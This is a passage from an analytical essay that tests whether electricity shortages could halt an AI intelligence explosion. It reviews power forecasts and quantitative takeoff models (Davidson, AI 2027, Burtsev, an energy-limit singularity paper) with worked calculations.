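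The actual figure is about two and a half times as high. The 3 GW covers only IT power, while the 25 GW includes cooling and other overhead, but after allowing for that, the forecast was still too low by about half. The United States probably had about 15 GW at the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's world total, and will pass 30 GW in the spring of 2027 if growth continues at 90% a year.

The forecast was low mainly because it treated the growth that utilities and analysts expected as the maximum feasible. Epoch AI called this conservative at the time and warned that cloud companies might shift capacity to AI if it proved more profitable. Epoch also expected the largest sites to depend on the grid. It thought a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build, but xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of existing turbines in months.

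The forecast of power's cost also looks wrong so far. Epoch AI expected the power needed per dollar of chips to double by 2030, which would raise the cost of powering them from 20% to 40% of the cost of the chips. In 2024 an H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. Anthropic's TPU systems cost up to $34,500 per kilowatt, including racks, so each dollar of equipment now seems to need less power.

It estimated that the largest training run spread over several sites would use 2 to 45 GW in 2030, a range so wide that it is very likely to include the actual figure. The central estimate of 8 GW assumed that the leading company would have a third of US AI capacity and use 80% of that for one run. Using that much for one run now looks unlikely, given how little of OpenAI's compute goes to final training runs.

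It is still unclear whether power will limit AI growth before chips do. Epoch AI predicted for a while that it would. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's later view that companies could probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030. Chips were also scarce in 2026, and US AI capacity grew about twice as fast as Epoch AI had thought the power supply would allow.

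## How quantitative models of AI takeoff treat energy

Premise 4 is that a shortage of electricity would stop an intelligence explosion and not merely slow it. Most mathematical models of AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from helping with research to far surpassing humans, can't test this directly because they don't include a power supply that one could cut to see what happens to progress. Some leave electricity out, others treat it as one of many things that affect the price or growth of compute, and very few set an explicit limit on it.

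A takeoff model that leaves out electricity can still show how much AI progress slows when compute grows more slowly, whatever the reason. But the omission is not evidence that electricity doesn't matter.

### Models without electricity

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built the Full Takeoff Model for his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). In this model, an AI system's capability depends on the effective compute used to train it. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe feedback loops in which better AI automates more tasks. This automation attracts investment and speeds up hardware progress, both of which lead to better AI.

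The model's main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earn doing it. Davidson predicts that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs.

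Davidson calculates how many human-level AIs can run at once from the date when someone first trains one, the computation each copy needs and the total computation available. Electricity isn't an input. He does expect a shortage of chips, and says in a footnote that demand for AI could push chip prices back up, so that the supply of chips determines how many AIs run. A user of the model could represent a power shortage by making compute grow more slowly, but a chip shortage of the same size would give the same result.

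Physical limits matter more in the part of the model that predicts economic growth. If cognitive labor became infinite while physical capital and technology stayed the same, GDP would rise only about fourfold. Power plants are physical capital, so a shortage of them could hold back the economy in this model even as AI kept getting more capable.

With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute has grown and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and updated inputs give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His inputs therefore underestimated the supply of compute, even though they made no allowance for power shortages.

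Davidson and Houlden's later estimate and the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues both hold compute fixed, which amounts to assuming that no new chips are added. This is a tighter limit than any likely power shortage would impose, so if acceleration is possible under that assumption, premise 4 is false.

### Electricity as a cost

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of AI development with a model of economic growth in which investment responds to the returns from AI. The variable closest to a power limit is an adjustment cost, an extra charge for expanding quickly. Epoch AI made this cost steep for physical compute because producing many chips quickly raises the cost of each additional chip. Slow grid connections could have a similar effect.

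In a common form of adjustment cost, the extra charge rises with the square of the growth rate. Suppose a company pays an extra 1% of the value of its chip stock to expand that stock by 10% in a year. To double the stock in a year, it would pay an extra 100%, so the new chips would cost twice as much as usual. (These figures are illustrative, not from *GATE*.) A tighter power limit would mean a steeper charge and slower growth in compute. But growth would never stop, because a rich enough investor can always pay the charge. Such a model therefore can't represent a utility that refuses a connection however much the customer offers.

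Adding only the market price of electricity to a model would make even less difference, because electricity is a small part of a site's cost. Doubling the price would delay a company's compute growth by only about three weeks. To represent a shortage, a model has to include the quantity of power available.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute would be available in this scenario. He expected chip efficiency to rise 1.35-fold a year and chip production 1.65-fold, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He then calculated how much power the chips would need.

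| End of year | Stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Power for each | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1,300 watts | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 1,000 watts | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | 750 watts | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 700 watts | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 550 watts | 62 GW |

Power is a result of this forecast and doesn't limit anything in it. The limits are advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory. After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

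Dean's forecast was close on chips but too low on power. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million. Epoch AI's power estimate for the same date was 30 GW, twice his figure. Total AI capacity is now around 50 GW, compared with his forecast of 29 GW for the end of 2026.

Dean puts AI's power use in the United States at 50 GW in 2027, about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. This share is a poor guide to how quickly new supply can arrive. Dean expects US capacity to rise by only 70 GW, from 1,280 GW in early 2025 to 1,350 GW. Over about the same period, AI's demand would rise by more than 40 GW, which is more than half of the added capacity. Much of that new capacity would be solar panels that rarely run at full output.

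If AI could get only 40 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, that would power about 65 million H100-equivalents at Dean's overall ratio of power to chips, instead of 100 million. The world would be about six months behind his forecast.

A power shortage would hardly affect the AIs doing the research. Dean expects the leading company to have about 10 GW and to use 6% of its compute to run these AIs, or around 0.6 GW if power divides the same way. By his estimate, that could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Experiments would take 35% of the company's compute, so a shortage would affect them more. The company could respond by shifting to experiments some of the 20% that serves customers.

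### Electricity as slower growth in compute

Other models take the growth of compute as an input, and a power shortage lowers that input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper finds a roughly linear relation between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

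If new grid plants were the only new source of power, US AI compute might grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, which is a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale. By the paper's rule, a time horizon that would have doubled every four months would then double about every 5.3 months. Progress would stop only if compute stopped growing, and compute would keep growing even if the power supply didn't.

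METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also takes compute growth as given. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

The AI Futures Model mentions energy only in a list of reasons why compute growth may slow, along with chip production, investment and recruiting. In its stages of takeoff, AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then improves itself without human help. The simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls and needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

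A tighter power limit would matter most in the simulations where the takeoff stalls. The fastest takeoffs usually happen because research taste improves quickly enough to speed up progress without more compute. With forecaEli Lifland's parameters, AI has a 26% chance of going from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. A power shortage would barely affect a takeoff of less than a year, because little new compute would arrive in that time anyway.

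Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. This is one of his main reasons, as he thinks such automation might make a substantial difference within a year. He therefore expects the omitted physical factors to speed up takeoff on balance, whereas a power shortage would slow it. The group has since revised the model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier dates and describes clear improvements in the modeling and evidence.

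### Burtsev's model

A teaching calculator from Stanford includes an explicit energy limit by setting the growth of compute supply equal to the slowest growth among chips, memory, energy and networking. This is too strict when there is power to spare. If the power supply started at ten times what the chips needed and grew 20% a year while the chips' needs doubled each year, power would run short after four and a half years, but the calculator would slow compute growth to 20% immediately.

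Burtsev avoids this problem by comparing the amount of compute available with the amount required. He measures capability, x, on a scale from 0, where AI stood in 2026, to 1, the most that present methods can achieve. Human-level AI is at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Capability grows at the rate

dx/dt = r × (1 − x)² × e^Φ

The baseline research rate, r, is 1/24 a year, which puts human-level AI in 2050 if AI doesn't help with research. The term (1 − x)² slows progress near the limit. The last term is the speed-up from using AI in research. It depends on how capable AI was half a year earlier, because an improvement takes time to reach the next system.

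The reproduction number, which has to exceed 1 for the feedback to amplify itself, is

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. This share rises from a half toward 1 as AI improves. Finally, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and equals 2/(1 − x).

Burtsev compares four strengths of feedback with a case that has none. The values of R below follow from his formula.

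| Scenario | a | R at human-level AI | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, R rises just above 1 and falls back before human-level AI arrives. AI still ends up far more advanced than it would have been without that brief period. Burtsev stresses that nobody has measured *a*, so these scenarios are illustrations and not forecasts.

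None of these scenarios includes a limit on hardware. Burtsev adds one with a deployability condition:

compute required for capability x ≤ compute that the infrastructure can support

If the condition fails, developers know how to build a more capable system but can't run it. The compute required rises 100-fold from human-level AI to superintelligence, or about 4.6-fold for every tenth of the capability scale. Available compute grows about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25).

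Headroom, F, is available compute divided by required compute at the moment the software for human-level AI is ready. If F is 2, there is twice as much compute as human-level AI needs.

### How long superintelligence has to wait

The wait for enough hardware follows directly from these numbers. Call the compute that human-level AI needs one unit. Available compute starts at F units and reaches F × e^(0.25t) after t years. Superintelligence needs 100 units, so

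F × e^(0.25t) = 100

t = ln(100/F) ÷ 0.25

The hardware takes about 10 years to be ready if F is 8 and nearly 16 if F is 2. Superintelligence requires both the software and the hardware, so it arrives after the longer of the two times. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, the software takes 11.8 years. The limit therefore causes no delay if F is 8, but it delays superintelligence by almost four years if F is 2.

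If F is 0.75, human-level AI itself is just over a year late, and superintelligence takes another 18 years.

The delay is much longer when software improves quickly. The table shows how many years the hardware limit adds at Burtsev's growth rate and at 2.5-fold annual growth in available compute.

| Scenario | 28% growth, F = 8 | 28% growth, F = 2 | 2.5-fold growth, F = 8 | 2.5-fold growth, F = 2 |
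|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly self-amplifying | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Transient takeoff | 7.4 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Rapid transition | 9.7 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

In the rapid scenario, the software takes only 0.45 years to go from human level to superintelligence, while the hardware takes 10 to 16 years at Burtsev's growth rate. To avoid any delay, the compute already in place when human-level AI arrives would have to be about 89 times what that AI needs. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, about 5 times would be enough.

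Comparing the scenarios at the same F understates the effect, because faster software progress also leaves less time to build before human-level AI arrives. If F is 8 in the weakly self-amplifying scenario, where human-level AI takes 12.9 years, the same construction schedule would give an F of only about 1 in the rapid scenario, where the software is ready after 4.5 years. In both scenarios, it would take 23 years for available compute to reach the level needed for superintelligence. Without the hardware limit, superintelligence arrives after 5 years in the rapid scenario and 25 in the weakly self-amplifying one. With the limit, it arrives after 23 and 25 years, so the rapid scenario's lead shrinks from 20 years to 2.

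These waits of a decade or more depend on very slow growth in compute. A site that got no new power but replaced a quarter of its chips each year with the best available would increase its compute by about 26% a year over the first four years. Burtsev's growth rate is therefore close to what AI companies could achieve with no new power.

A more realistic shortage would cause a shorter delay. With F at 2, the hardware for superintelligence would take 3.9 years if US AI compute kept growing 2.7-fold a year. It would take 5.3 years at 2.1-fold, the rough estimate for growth with new grid plants alone, and 4.7 years at 2.3-fold, the estimate with on-site generation as well. If the software were ready first, the power shortage would therefore postpone superintelligence by 9 to 16 months but not prevent it, though that is a long time in an intelligence explosion.

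The waits above assume constant growth, but growth might slow as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, while building a data center or power plant for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. A gigawatt site can now cost $45 billion.

### Whether the feedback itself could stop

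Burtsev's hardware limit can't confirm premise 4, because the wait eventually ends as long as available compute keeps growing. The model would produce a permanent stop only if compute stopped growing before reaching 100 units.

A power shortage could have a larger effect if it also weakened the feedback, which Burtsev's hardware scenarios don't include. In the weakly self-amplifying scenario, R peaks at about 1.06, so reducing a by just over 5% would keep R below 1 throughout. In the rapid scenario, R is 3.7 when human-level AI arrives, and a would have to fall by almost three quarters to bring R below 1 at that point.

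Progress also continues if R falls below 1. In the smooth scaling scenario, R is always below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

Longer development cycles would slow the feedback without changing R. A gain can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however fast the research is. If R is 2, a gain can grow at most fourfold in a year with six-month cycles, but only about 1.6-fold if waiting for a power connection for each new system stretched the cycle to 18 months.

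### Whether superintelligence needs 100 times the compute

The factor of 100 is an assumption, and the whole waiting-time calculation depends on it. The next table shows the hardware wait at F = 2 and at other values of F.

| Rise in required compute | Wait at 28% growth | Wait at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold or less | None | None |
| 10-fold | 6.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 100-fold | 15.6 years | 4.3 years |
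| 10,000-fold | 34.1 years | 9.3 years |

Dean assumes that the compute needed to run each copy falls. In his forecast, the most intelligent model shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Hardware would therefore cause no delay. Dean gets this result by assuming an extreme burst of algorithmic progress, so it is at least as speculative as Burtsev's 100-fold rise.

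Because of this disagreement, the two models give opposite results for how much a power shortage would delay a fast takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, takeoff is fastest when software can improve without more compute, so a shortage has little effect. In Burtsev's model, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute no matter how quickly the software improves, so the fastest scenario has the longest delay.

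Burtsev's assumption is least convincing in that fastest scenario. He intends the 100-fold rise to already account for more efficient algorithms. But if AI researchers made decades' worth of progress in less than six months, they would probably also find ways to run the new systems on less hardware. If they reduced the requirement by another factor of ten, the wait at 2.5-fold annual growth and F at 2 would fall from 4.3 years to 1.8. However, past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, so some of these reductions might themselves require more compute.

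### A mathematical limit from energy

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use physics to limit how fast AI can improve. They ask when capability could become infinite at a finite date, which is a much stricter definition of an explosion than most people use. They calculate the limit in four steps:

1. Start with the power entering the data center and subtract cooling and conversion losses. For example, a cooling system that removes four watts of heat for each watt it uses leaves 80% of the power for computing.
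2. Use Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to find the greatest number of bits the site can erase each second.
3. Multiply by the most capability that a developer could gain from each erased bit.
4. Multiply by Φ(I), which describes how much the current capability, I, speeds up further progress. (This is a different quantity from Burtsev's Φ.)

The result is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × s × P ÷ (k × T × ln 2)

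where s is the capability gained per erased bit, P is the usable power, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

The paper proves that if power has a maximum, capability I can't become infinite at a finite date as long as Φ(I) grows slowly enough. The exact requirement, called the Osgood condition, is that the area under the curve 1/Φ(I), from the current capability to infinity, is infinite. With limited power, rising capability can cover only a finite part of that area each year, so it stays finite at every date.

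The table shows the fastest growth the limit allows. Capability starts at 1, and the units are chosen so that everything after Φ(I) in the formula equals 1 per year at full power.

| Φ(I) | Full power | Half power |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of I | 36 times after 10 years | 12 times after 10 years |
| I | 22,000 times after 10 years | 150 times after 10 years |
| I to the power 1.1 | Infinite after 10 years | Infinite after 20 years |
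| I² | Infinite after 1 year | Infinite after 2 years |

The first two rows satisfy the condition, so the theorem rules out infinite capability. But it still allows a 22,000-fold increase in ten years, which most people would call an explosion. The last two rows fail the condition, so the theorem does not rule out infinite capability, and halving the power only doubles the shortest possible time to reach it. The theorem therefore gives little support to premise 4. The paper also suggests that operators could use power caps to prevent runaway growth, but a cap guarantees this only if Φ satisfies the condition.

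Another part of the paper, more useful for premise 4, adds up the feedback from software, compute, data and energy, and says that capability could become infinite if the total exponent is above 1. If software contributes 0.8 and growing compute contributes 0.3, a power cap that stopped compute from growing would reduce the total from 1.1 to 0.8, and growth would slow down instead of accelerating. If software alone contributed 1.1, growth would still accelerate under the cap. The paper gives no measured values for these exponents.

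### Whether anyone can measure the conditions

Operators can measure a site's power, temperature and cooling. The other quantities in the energy limit are much harder.

Jafari and colleagues give no value for the capability gained per erased bit. Better algorithms would presumably raise it, so a limit based on today's value would soon be out of date. A lasting limit would have to use the highest value that any future algorithm could reach, which nobody knows. They also say that software feedback alone could make capability infinite even if resources were frozen. If that feedback works by raising the capability gained per bit, their claim contradicts an energy limit that treats this gain as fixed.

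Landauer's principle also sets an extremely loose limit. At room temperature, one gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. The 700,000 H100s that a one-gigawatt site can hold perform about 7 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would be about 500,000 times higher than the rate at which the chips erased bits.

Whether Φ satisfies the condition depends on its behavior as capability goes to infinity, but it can be measured only at capabilities that AI has already reached. Suppose Φ(I) is either I or I + I²/10,000. At a capability of 100, the two differ by only 1%, which is too little to detect reliably with any benchmark. Yet only the first satisfies the condition. In the units of the table, the second would allow infinite capability after about nine years.

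The paper proposes a practical test that estimates the percentage change in the speed of progress for each 1% rise in capability. A sustained result above 1 would be a warning of runaway growth. Adding a constant to every capability score changes this result, although the paper claims it doesn't. For example, if capability grows exponentially, the correct result is exactly 1, but adding 10 to every score raises it to 1.5 when the original score is 20. The paper sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date, so the choice of date could determine whether the test gives a warning.
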